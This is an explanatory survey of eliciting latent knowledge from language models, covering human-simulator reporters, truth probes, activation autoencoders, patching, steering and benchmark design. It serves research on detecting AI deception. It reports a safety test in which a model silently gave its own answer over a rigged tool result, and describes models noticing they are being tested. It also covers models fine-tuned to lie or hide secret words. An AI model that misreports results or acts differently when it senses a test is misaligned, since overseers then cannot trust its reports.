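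Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and turns that into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The table gives their answers to the question "Is the diamond there?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label the case? |
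|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect false image | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

Success on the cases people can label shows that a reporter distinguishes "the diamond is there" from "the diamond is visibly gone", but not that it distinguishes "the diamond is there" from "the diamond is gone and the camera shows a false image". A person watching the video can't make the second distinction, just as Dretske's zoo visitor can't tell a zebra from a painted mule. But the predictor has the information needed to make it, so a reporter could use that information.

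More data of the same kind does not help, because the labels come from people watching videos. Let y(x) be the label for case x, and suppose the human simulator copies the labellers perfectly. Then

errors of the human simulator = 0,

errors of the direct translator = number of labelled cases in which its answer differs from y(x).

If people label only cases that they judge correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, however many cases there are. If people mistake a false image for the diamond and label it "yes", only the direct translator disagrees with the label. Mistakes in the labels therefore favour the human simulator.

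### What the remedies add

One remedy is to get labels from someone who has more information than the viewers, such as a person who operates the vault and secretly tampers with the camera. This adds false images that fool a viewer, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer now makes errors. But Christiano and colleagues describe a better simulator that would avoid these errors. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits one of them, while the viewer thinks of only three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates a person checking all hundred would get the case right, but it would still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

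AI assistants could teach people more physics, and people could then label some of those cases too. However, training a network to predict well may take much less computing power than discovering the same facts in a form that people can follow. The predictor might then still account for tricks that the assistants could not explain with the same amount of computing power. A more speculative remedy is for people to adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. But this model might have no part that corresponds to a diamond, so people could use it to label only the videos.

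Each of these remedies brings a harder alternative into the training data, and leaves out others that are harder still. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider choosing between reporters by how they work:

- **Penalise complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to locate a few concepts. But if the predictor represents the world as, say, trillions of atoms, locating "diamond" could be the more complicated task.
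- **Penalise computing time.** A direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. This helps only if simulating a person is expensive enough on the training cases, and they think that a cleverly chosen dataset might ensure this.
- **Penalise reliance on late activations.** The predictor computes the video last, and a human simulator needs the video. But suppose a robber first fixes the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is fixed, it is clear what people will believe, although the theft is still undecided. A bad reporter could therefore answer early.

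"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a remedy if it would fail in even one plausible situation. Its arguments show that these remedies aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often training would produce a human simulator in practice.

### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a testable version of the problem. They took eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, and fine-tuned each model on each set separately, which gave 96 models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic error when it names Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he endorses 25 + 31 = 66. Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he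 answers according to whether it is east of Greenwich, so he puts Sydney in the north.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. Where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that tracks the truth would have an AUROC of 1, and one that tracks the model's output would have an AUROC of 0.

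Mallen and colleagues summarised their results by

share of the gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct labels for Alice's prompts and tested on her other prompts. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on his own prompts. In a harder version, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The table shows four of the seven methods.

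| Probe | From Alice to Bob | From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the prompt alone | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means on the prompt alone | 76% | 69% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |

On the hard questions, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so almost all the information was still there, and the other probes lacked the right direction. Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

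Mallen and colleagues advise caution about the contrast pairs. The activations for these pairs come from the added answer, where the fine-tuning data had nothing, so the results depend on how the fine-tuned model happens to behave there. Bob's rule may affect the network less at that point than when the model is about to answer. The probes that use only the prompt avoid this problem, and their lower figures are safer to rely on.

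Contrast-consistent search trains without labels, so in principle it could train on questions that nobody can answer. But when the researchers trained it on all the questions from both characters, the share it recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%.

These results show that a probe can separate the truth from what the model says, but not that it can separate the truth from what people would believe. A competent person who checks 25 + 31 gets 56 whichever name is in the prompt, so a human simulator would also have passed. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their models rarely produce anything that is hard for people to evaluate. In some tasks, the model's answers to Bob's prompts are also truthful. For example, the question about Sydney is "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?", and "Yes" is correct because Bob does think so.

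The reverse experiment gives more reason to worry about human simulators. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers did not follow the model's output on Alice's prompts either, which suggests that the network computes Bob's answer even when it outputs Alice's. A network might likewise compute what people would believe in every case, and a reporter could then pick up those beliefs as easily as the truth.

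Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without saying what the right answer is. They recorded how the probes at all layers scored Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But the cases that should be flagged all name Bob and the rest all name Alice, so the detector might have responded to the name. It did worse on the three tasks where the model's behaviour hardly changed with the name, which suggests it responded mostly to the behaviour. Even there the AUROC was usually 0.7 to 0.9, so the name may have contributed.

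Other researchers have varied the source of the falsehood. Mallen and colleagues describe 2023 benchmarks by Roger and colleagues that are closer to the diamond story. In these benchmarks, models learn to predict several measurements of an outcome, and the test is whether a probe can still detect the outcome when the measurements are wrong. Later tests include von Klinski and colleagues' 15 personas and the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie. Mallen and colleagues left a still harder case for future work, in which a model always uses the same untruthful procedure and that procedure happens to give true answers wherever people can check. A probe trained on the checkable questions could learn that procedure instead of the truth.

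### Translating activations into text

The probes in these experiments give one number per question, and someone has to think of the question first. Some newer tools instead describe an activation in ordinary English. Interest in them has grown because developers can no longer rely on models to write out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that improving and evaluating monitors that inspect activations directly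 has become more urgent.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

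‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect recovery. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nobody labels the descriptions as true or false, so this training doesn't reward human simulation the way the diamond reporter's training does. But the verbaliser writes nonsense if this training starts from scratch, so the researchers first train it to produce summaries that Claude wrote after reading the text up to that point. It therefore begins by describing what a reader would get from the text, which may not be what the network represents.

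The descriptions often contain false details. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

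Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, shows how much the apparent quality of such a tool depends on the alternatives. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the description of one activation with eight descriptions from other conversations. The reconstructor turned each description back into an activation, which was scored by how closely it matched the original activation. The right description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model change a single claim in the right description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The right description scored higher than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the true rate could well be 50%.

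Rewording a description without changing its meaning made little difference, so the failure doesn't seem to come from a private code between the two networks. Denamganaï attributes it to the training, which compares each reconstruction with one activation and never requires a description to rule anything out. A description can then identify the conversation but be too vague to determine what is true in it.

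The 60.2% may be too low, because it rests on the assumption that the tool's description was true. If a claim was already false before it was changed, the comparison is between two false claims. If this happened in half the cases, and the original won half of those by chance, it would have won about 70% of the rest, since 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60. On the other hand, the comparison uses the real activation, which a person reading the description never sees. All the changed claims were also about the content of the conversation, so anyone could check them by reading it. Claims about what the model intends, which matter most for oversight, were not tested here.

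Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, change what the training rewards. Suppose an activation is a single number. One description implies that the number is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and another that it follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1. In both cases the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the usual training treats the two descriptions alike. Lek and colleagues instead model the whole range of activations compatible with a description, which can reward the description for excluding possibilities. Their method kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims. However, it still compares different activations rather than true and false descriptions of the same activation. Denamganaï suggests adding the comparison between true and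 false descriptions to the training.

### Finding labelled cases of deception

To score a reporter on deception, a researcher needs cases in which a model said something false and knew it was false. The researcher can often easily check that the statement was false, but whether the model knew is what the reporter is supposed to find out. Denamganaï points out that any experiment that labels descriptions of what a model knew as true or false has either solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or assumed it away.

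A safety test of Claude Opus 4.6 shows the difficulty. The model had to use a code tool on a sum whose answer is 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The testers could label this as a misreport, but not as deception. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

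Researchers can also plant a secret in a model, so that they know the right answer in advance. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses twelve models fine-tuned to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying it. The verbalisers were trained only on the original models, yet their descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the tokens.

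The usual objection to such tools, text inversion, is that a verbaliser may just reproduce the text near the token it describes. It can't copy the secret word, because the model never says it, but it could recover a hint about something that circles the earth and guess "moon", as most readers would. It would be useful to give the same hints to the original model, which has no secret, and compare the descriptions. If the original model's descriptions named the word just as often, the word's appearance would not be evidence that the tool had revealed something hidden.

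Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, a harder and more open-ended task than choosing between two named answers. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without the data that had caused the misalignment. But an agent that follows up many leads can succeed even if most of them are false, so the result supports using the tool to suggest hypotheses more than it supports trusting any one description.

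Their best-known application concerns whether a model thinks it is being tested, a belief that nobody planted. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Since the researchers could not observe what the model believed, they compared conditions in which the belief should be more or less common. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, where only 2 of 50 coding transcripts had such a mention. They also mentioned it less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

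*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these comparisons show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and real use. But evaluations tend to look artificial, so a state that tracked artificial-looking text could produce the same results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced this risk by including real requests flagged as harmful, which resemble safety tests, and by not counting descriptions that only mentioned a test-like format. Fully separating the two possibilities would require prompts that look artificial but that the model believes are real, and nobody can label those without already knowing what the model believes.

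## Do causal experiments also depend on a comparison?

Probes and verbalisers only read a network's activations, so their success doesn't show that the network uses what they detect. If changing an activation also changes the network's answer, the activation must have helped to produce that answer. Perhaps researchers could use such experiments to settle what a network knows without choosing alternatives to test.

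The standard experiment is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it in three steps:

1. Run a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The model answers "Rome".
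3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position. The network computes everything after that point as usual.

If the answer moves towards Paris, the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the later layers used it. Researchers usually measure the move with logits, the scores a network gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then

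patching effect = (D patched − D altered) / (D clean − D altered).

If D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8 = 0.75, so the patch restored three-quarters of the preference for Paris over Rome.

A patch can leave the output unchanged even when the patched component holds relevant information, although *PatchLens* (2026) says an unchanged output means the information was somewhere else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a network that answers correctly only if two components both have the right information. Copying one of them from the clean run into the altered run doesn't correct the answer, because the other is still wrong. Copying either one from the altered run into the clean run changes the answer, so this direction reveals both components. If either component is enough by itself,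 copying one into the altered run restores the correct answer, but copying one into the clean run has no effect.

### What the altered prompt can reveal

The activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry several pieces of information, including the language of the sentence and the landmark it mentions. Heimersheim and Nanda use this prompt to show that the choice of altered prompt determines which piece a researcher can find:

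| Original prompt | Altered prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | The language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | The landmark and the recall of its location |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Which fact about the landmark to recall |

A simplified sum shows why. Suppose that

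activation = language + landmark + fact requested + everything else.

Replacing the Colosseum activation with the Louvre activation changes it by landmark(Louvre) − landmark(Colosseum). The other terms are the same in both runs, so they cancel, just as anything common to true and false statements cancels in a difference-of-means probe. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) makes the same point about whole sets of components. Patching deletes only information that varies between the prompts, so the task the components have to perform depends partly on the test. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". The study therefore used two kinds of altered prompt, one that swaps the letter of the correct answer and one that swaps its content.

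An altered prompt can also make the test too easy. Suppose an activation represents only that the Eiffel Tower is in France. Copying it into the run about the Colosseum could still change the answer from Rome to Paris, because Paris is the most likely French city. If the altered prompt were about a landmark in Lyon, the activation would be the same in both runs and copying it would do nothing. Only the comparison with Lyon tests whether the activation represents the city rather than only the country, much as "Paris is in Belgium" tests more than "Paris is in Japan".

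Zhang and Nanda found that such choices change the results. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name into the answer. Patching missed most of the name movers when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", but almost every version of patching found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

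They also compared two ways of altering the name of a landmark or other subject in a prompt, which were replacing it with a similar name and adding random noise to its token vectors. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacement did. Earlier researchers had used noise and taken the peak to show where the network recalls facts. A noised name resembles the invented cities in the three-class tests, since the network may no longer recognise any landmark. If so, the experiment doesn't separate identifying the landmark from detecting that the prompt names one.

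Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts how the network normally works. In ordinary sentences about John and Mary, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other, whereas replacement kept the normal pattern but swapped the names' roles.

### Why this word rather than that one?

D is also a contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it ignores components that raise both answers' logits equally, such as one that makes any city more likely. They describe it as measuring how far the model knows the correct answer, but it does so only relative to the chosen wrong answer. A patch could move the model from Rome towards Paris while making London more likely than either, and D would not show the change in London.

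D can also rise when the logit of the correct answer does not. Suppose the logits in the altered run are 2 for Paris and 8 for Rome. A patch that merely damages the network might lower Rome's logit to 5, which raises D from −6 to −3. If D was 6 in the clean run, the patching effect is 3/12 = 0.25, even though the logit for Paris is still 2. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

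Measuring only the probability of the correct answer avoids the need to choose a wrong answer for comparison, but it can miss components that work against the correct answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with names, that probability averaged 0.03 in the altered run, so such a component could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. This measure missed one such component that the logit difference detected.

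Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a model chose one word rather than another. GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Methods that explain this choice without comparing it to an alternative often attribute it mostly to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". The important word is "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking".

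One of their methods erases a word from the prompt and measures

(fall in the score of "barking") − (fall in the score of "crying").

A word that supports both verbs equally scores zero. Yin and Neubig tested this method and two related ones on minimal pairs, where they knew which earlier word determined the correct form. Overall, the contrastive versions identified that word better than the ordinary versions, which did not always beat random scores. The contrastive versions also helped people predict which of two words GPT-2 would prefer.

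The last step of a language model shows why the explanation changes with the alternative. The network computes each logit by multiplying its final activation h by a list of weights u for that token, so

logit(barking) − logit(crying) = (u_barking − u_crying) · h.

Only the part of h along the direction u_barking − u_crying affects this preference. Replacing "crying" with "walking" changes the direction. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), by Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, applies a similar idea to text classifiers. They keep only the features of a representation that separate two possible labels, to ask which label a feature supports and against which alternative.

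### Steering along a truth direction

Unlike patching, which needs two prompts, steering adds a truth direction to an activation on a single prompt. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this with the directions from their three-class probe and several others. They gave the model the beginning of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation at its last token forwards or backwards along a direction. They then measured the change in the log probability of the correct ending and of a random ending with the same number of tokens.

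Two directions of shift and two endings give four measurements per statement. The effect of interest is

(correct, forwards − correct, backwards) − (random, forwards − random, backwards).

Subtracting the backward shift's result from the forward shift's removes any damage that both shifts do equally. Subtracting the result for the random ending removes changes that affect all tokens alike. To compare models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided the remaining difference by the variation their statistical model left unexplained, and took the absolute value. The table shows pooled results for 16 models and three topics, with shifts of three standard deviations of the probe's scores.

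| Source of the direction | Effect | Model–topic combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Ordinary three-class probe | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Two-direction probe | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

These results show that changes along the directions affect the model's next word, which no probe score can show. A direction can have this effect even if its probe classifies badly. The two-direction probe confidently called most statements about invented cities true or false, yet it steered the model about as well as the new probe.

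But because the effect is an absolute value, it doesn't show which way the model's output changed. A direction would score just as high if shifting towards "true" along it made "Latvia" less likely instead of more likely. Averaging absolute values also gives a positive number when the real effect is zero, so the small effect for the difference of means may be partly noise.

The random ending leaves a larger question open. After "The city of Riga is in", most random words are neither countries nor likely to come next. A direction that made every Baltic country more likely would therefore raise "Latvia" more than the random word. Suppose the changes in log probability were as follows:

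| Ending | Forwards | Backwards | Forwards − backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | +0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Estonia | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| A random word | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

In this made-up case, the effect on "Latvia" is 0.8 compared with the random word but only 0.1 compared with "Estonia". The model uses the direction, but mainly to distinguish countries near Riga from unrelated words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's results do not rule this out, because their design does not include the comparison with "Estonia".

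In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues used a closer alternative. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 1,024 factual questions and compared the correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, taken from another question. A person's name, for instance, was up against another person's name. They added truth directions at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

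Directions that work in a single domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore rose by about 5% and fell by about 7%, respectively. These small changes were largest where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and steering had almost no effect where the wrong answer was more probable.

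The effective domain-specific directions mostly lowered the wrong answer's probability and left the correct answer's about the same. The general direction raised both probabilities, but raised the wrong answer's more. A researcher who measured only the correct answer would have concluded that the general direction worked and the domain-specific ones had little effect.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction fails because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, whereas the questions test only facts. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm. If the general direction only combines narrower ones, the network may not use it as a unit. It could then be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

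Matching the type of answer rules out a direction that favours any person's name, but a random name is still rarely a natural mistake. The model initially preferred the wrong answer in only about a tenth of the questions, so most of the wrong answers were probably easy to reject. A direction that suppressed names unrelated to the question would produce the same gain as one that suppressed falsehoods. Separating the two would require wrong answers that the model associates with the subject, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace.

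### Does the network normally use this route?

Patching and steering can give misleading evidence that a network uses the information. They can create activations that no ordinary sentence produces, and the network may then reach the expected answer by a route it doesn't normally take. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions switched them on.

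Liu and Chen then trained directions to change whether a model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". When the planted pathways produced visibly unusual activity, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions depended mainly on those pathways. Checking whether the altered activations looked normal did not help identify these interventions, because their activations were often closer to ordinary ones than those of the other interventions.

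This seems to be much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on activity outside the normal range of individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one test of subject-verb agreement, but only when the researchers barred the method from using the most obvious directions. The low figures don't rule out pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual, because the researchers' check often misses them.

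*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing whether patching a component restores a behaviour, whether removing the component destroys it, and whether both results hold for new prompts. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses patching to study how models read code with conflicting cues, stresses that the results depend on the prompts, the contrast and the measure. Researchers can remove a component without using a second prompt, but they still have to choose which behaviour to measure. If they measure only the model's preference for Paris over Rome, a component that separates Paris from Lyon may appear to do nothing.

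## How should the alternatives for a test be chosen?

A researcher who trains a probe, ranks answers or patches an activation has to decide what to compare the truth with. The easiest method, which Azaria and Mitchell used, is to replace the correct value in a statement with a random one from a table of facts. This can make thousands of false statements in seconds, but many are as absurd as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the test also depends on how many values a column of the table has. An element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in any of about 200 countries, so scores on the two topics are hard to compare. They also note that the table may contain facts the model never learned.

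A stricter method replaces one element of a true sentence with another of the same type. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also requires the result to be fluent and plausible. But a substitute of the right type can still produce a sentence that is easy to reject, such as "Lima is the capital of Australia." A close substitute may produce a true sentence. For example, "Lima is in the United States" is true of Lima, Ohio.

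Gekhman and colleagues sampled the alternatives from a model's own errors, which guarantees that at least one model gives those wrong answers. But each model then gets a different test, so comparing models by their scores is no longer fair.

A researcher can also build cases in which truth and one other property disagree, such as a correct answer that breaks an instruction. These cases give the clearest results, but only about properties that someone has thought of. For example, the probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on data about cities and Spanish words passed their test of truth against likelihood but failed their test of truth against compliance with instructions.

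### Small edits by experts

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to edit test examples by hand, changing as little as possible while changing the right answer. The edited versions of one example form its contrast set. Because most of the text stays the same, accidental cues in the original usually remain, and a model that relies on them will give the old answer. They measure consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right.

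Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets. In five of them, each original had exactly one edited version, so we can compare the consistency with the product of the two accuracies, which is the consistency we would expect if the errors were unrelated. The table shows three of these five datasets.

| Task | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits | Consistency | Product of the accuracies |
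|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 77.4% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 29.8% |

Consistency adds little to the accuracies in the first two tasks, but it is more informative in the third, where the program has to choose which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A program that always chose the same word for both sentences would get one of each pair right and have a consistency of zero. The low consistency suggests that the program often did this.

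The edits did not make the examples much harder for people. On the film reviews, human accuracy was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after, although the people tested were the researchers. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took between 17 and 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the test would reflect that model's quirks. They also stress that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one, since nobody can write every relevant edit.

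### Difficult negatives with a cue of their own

Research on models that match images to captions shows how a harder test can become easy in a new way. CLIP, the best-known of these models, turns an image and a caption into two vectors and scores how well they match. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) had such models pick out each image's caption from the captions for 5,000 images. BLIP, another model, ranked a right caption first for 81% of the images, and for 69% when the researchers shuffled the words of every caption. For CLIP the figure fell from 50% to 34%. Most of the other captions described quite different scenes, so a model could often identify the right one from its words without using their order.

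The researchers then wrote wrong captions using the same words as the correct ones. On pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", CLIP and BLIP each chose correctly 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With one correct caption and four reorderings of it, CLIP chose correctly 46% of the time and BLIP 32%, where guessing gives 20%.

However, nobody needs a picture to reject "the grass is eating the horse". Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, gave the captions to two programs that never received the images. One rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other rates its grammar. On nine of ten existing tasks, the better of the two beat all 17 CLIP models they tested. Four of the ten tasks came from Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The table leaves out one of the four, a second word-order task with similar results:

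| How the wrong captions differ | Guessing | Best CLIP model | Better text-only program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap roles | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Two objects swap attributes | 50% | 63% | 83% |
| Words in a different order | 20% | 45% | 74% |

Because odd wording can give away the wrong caption, later successes on the same tests are less convincing. The CLIP models' failures still count, since they did badly even with that cue available. Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP to reject captions with swapped words. Compared with ordinary training on the same images, this raised its accuracy on old-style swaps from 69% to 94%, but on new swaps that read naturally, only from 71% to 76%. Much of the first gain probably came from learning to spot odd sentences.

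The natural swaps come from SugarCrepe, the test that Hsieh and colleagues built to remove the cue. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions, and people discarded any that still fitted the image. For each remaining pair, the researchers calculated

gap = score of the right caption − score of the wrong caption

for both text-only programs. They then balanced the set, so that for every pair with gaps of, say, 0.3 and −0.1, another had gaps of about −0.3 and 0.1. Both programs therefore scored about 50% by construction.

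Other text-only programs did much better. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, report these averages on SugarCrepe:

| Program | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The grammar program that Hsieh and colleagues balanced against | 52.7% |
| Two close relatives of that program | 67.8% and 68.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL, a language model | 79.5% |
| A caption writer, without the image | 82.4% |
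| A small CLIP model, with the image | 72.9% |

The best CLIP models in Hsieh and colleagues' study score about 82% on average, no better than the caption writer. Balancing a test against one program removes the cues that program detects but may leave others.

An average near chance can also hide a strong cue. In one type of SugarCrepe item, the wrong caption mentions an extra object and is therefore longer. Llama 2 13B chose the right caption in 92% of these items when Udandarao and colleagues used the total log probability, which favours short texts, but in only 16% when they used the average per token. Always choosing the opposite caption would have turned that 16% into 84%, so there is a cue under both methods. The second method still averaged 52.5% over all seven types of item. For the same reason, GPT-2's score of 44.4% on SugarCrepe without images, reported in *Whispers from the Neighbors*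 (2026), doesn't show that the captions contain no cues. The paper treats SugarCrepe as the exception among tests that a language model can solve without images.

Newer tests change the design instead of only filtering the captions. SugarCrepe++ gives each image two correct captions with different wording, and both must score higher than the wrong one, as *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes SugarCrepe++ as more trustworthy than SugarCrepe. *Auto-Comp* (2026) uses a program to swap words in simple captions, which keeps their length the same, and checks for remaining cues with a language model that doesn't see the images.

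Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, also edit the image. One picture might show a red tin and the other the same scene with a blue tin. To pass, a model must score the "red" caption higher for the first picture and the "blue" caption higher for the second. A text-only program always fails because it gives each caption the same score with either picture, and so ranks the same caption higher both times. All 22 CLIP-style models they tested scored at or below chance. Scores below chance may come from models barely responding to the edit, which changes only 8% of the pixels on average, rather than from matching pictures to the wrong captions. A model that barely responds to the edit tends to rank the same caption higher for both pictures.

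A truth probe could be tested the same way, by pairing both Paris and Tokyo with each of France and Japan. A probe that only detected a preference for "France" would fail, because "France" is right for one city and wrong for the other. But a probe that detected close association between a city and a country would still pass, so this design controls for single words but not for every combination of them.

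New tests still contain cues. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, wrote questions with a near and a far wrong answer. They included 500 about parts and wholes, where one wrong answer might be that the pants are wearing the man. Six models that answer questions about images got 66% to 95% of these right when shown only a grey square, although guessing gives 33%. Chodavarapu also trained three models on the near and far answers, which mostly taught them to choose between options. LLaVA-NeXT improved from 63% to 86% on a separate multiple-choice test of where objects are, but no model gained more than about three points when judging single statements as true or false.

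### Could the probe have learned the labels by itself?

Even with well-chosen negatives, a probe may succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this with a second task whose labels are random. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it throughout, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn this only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define

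selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

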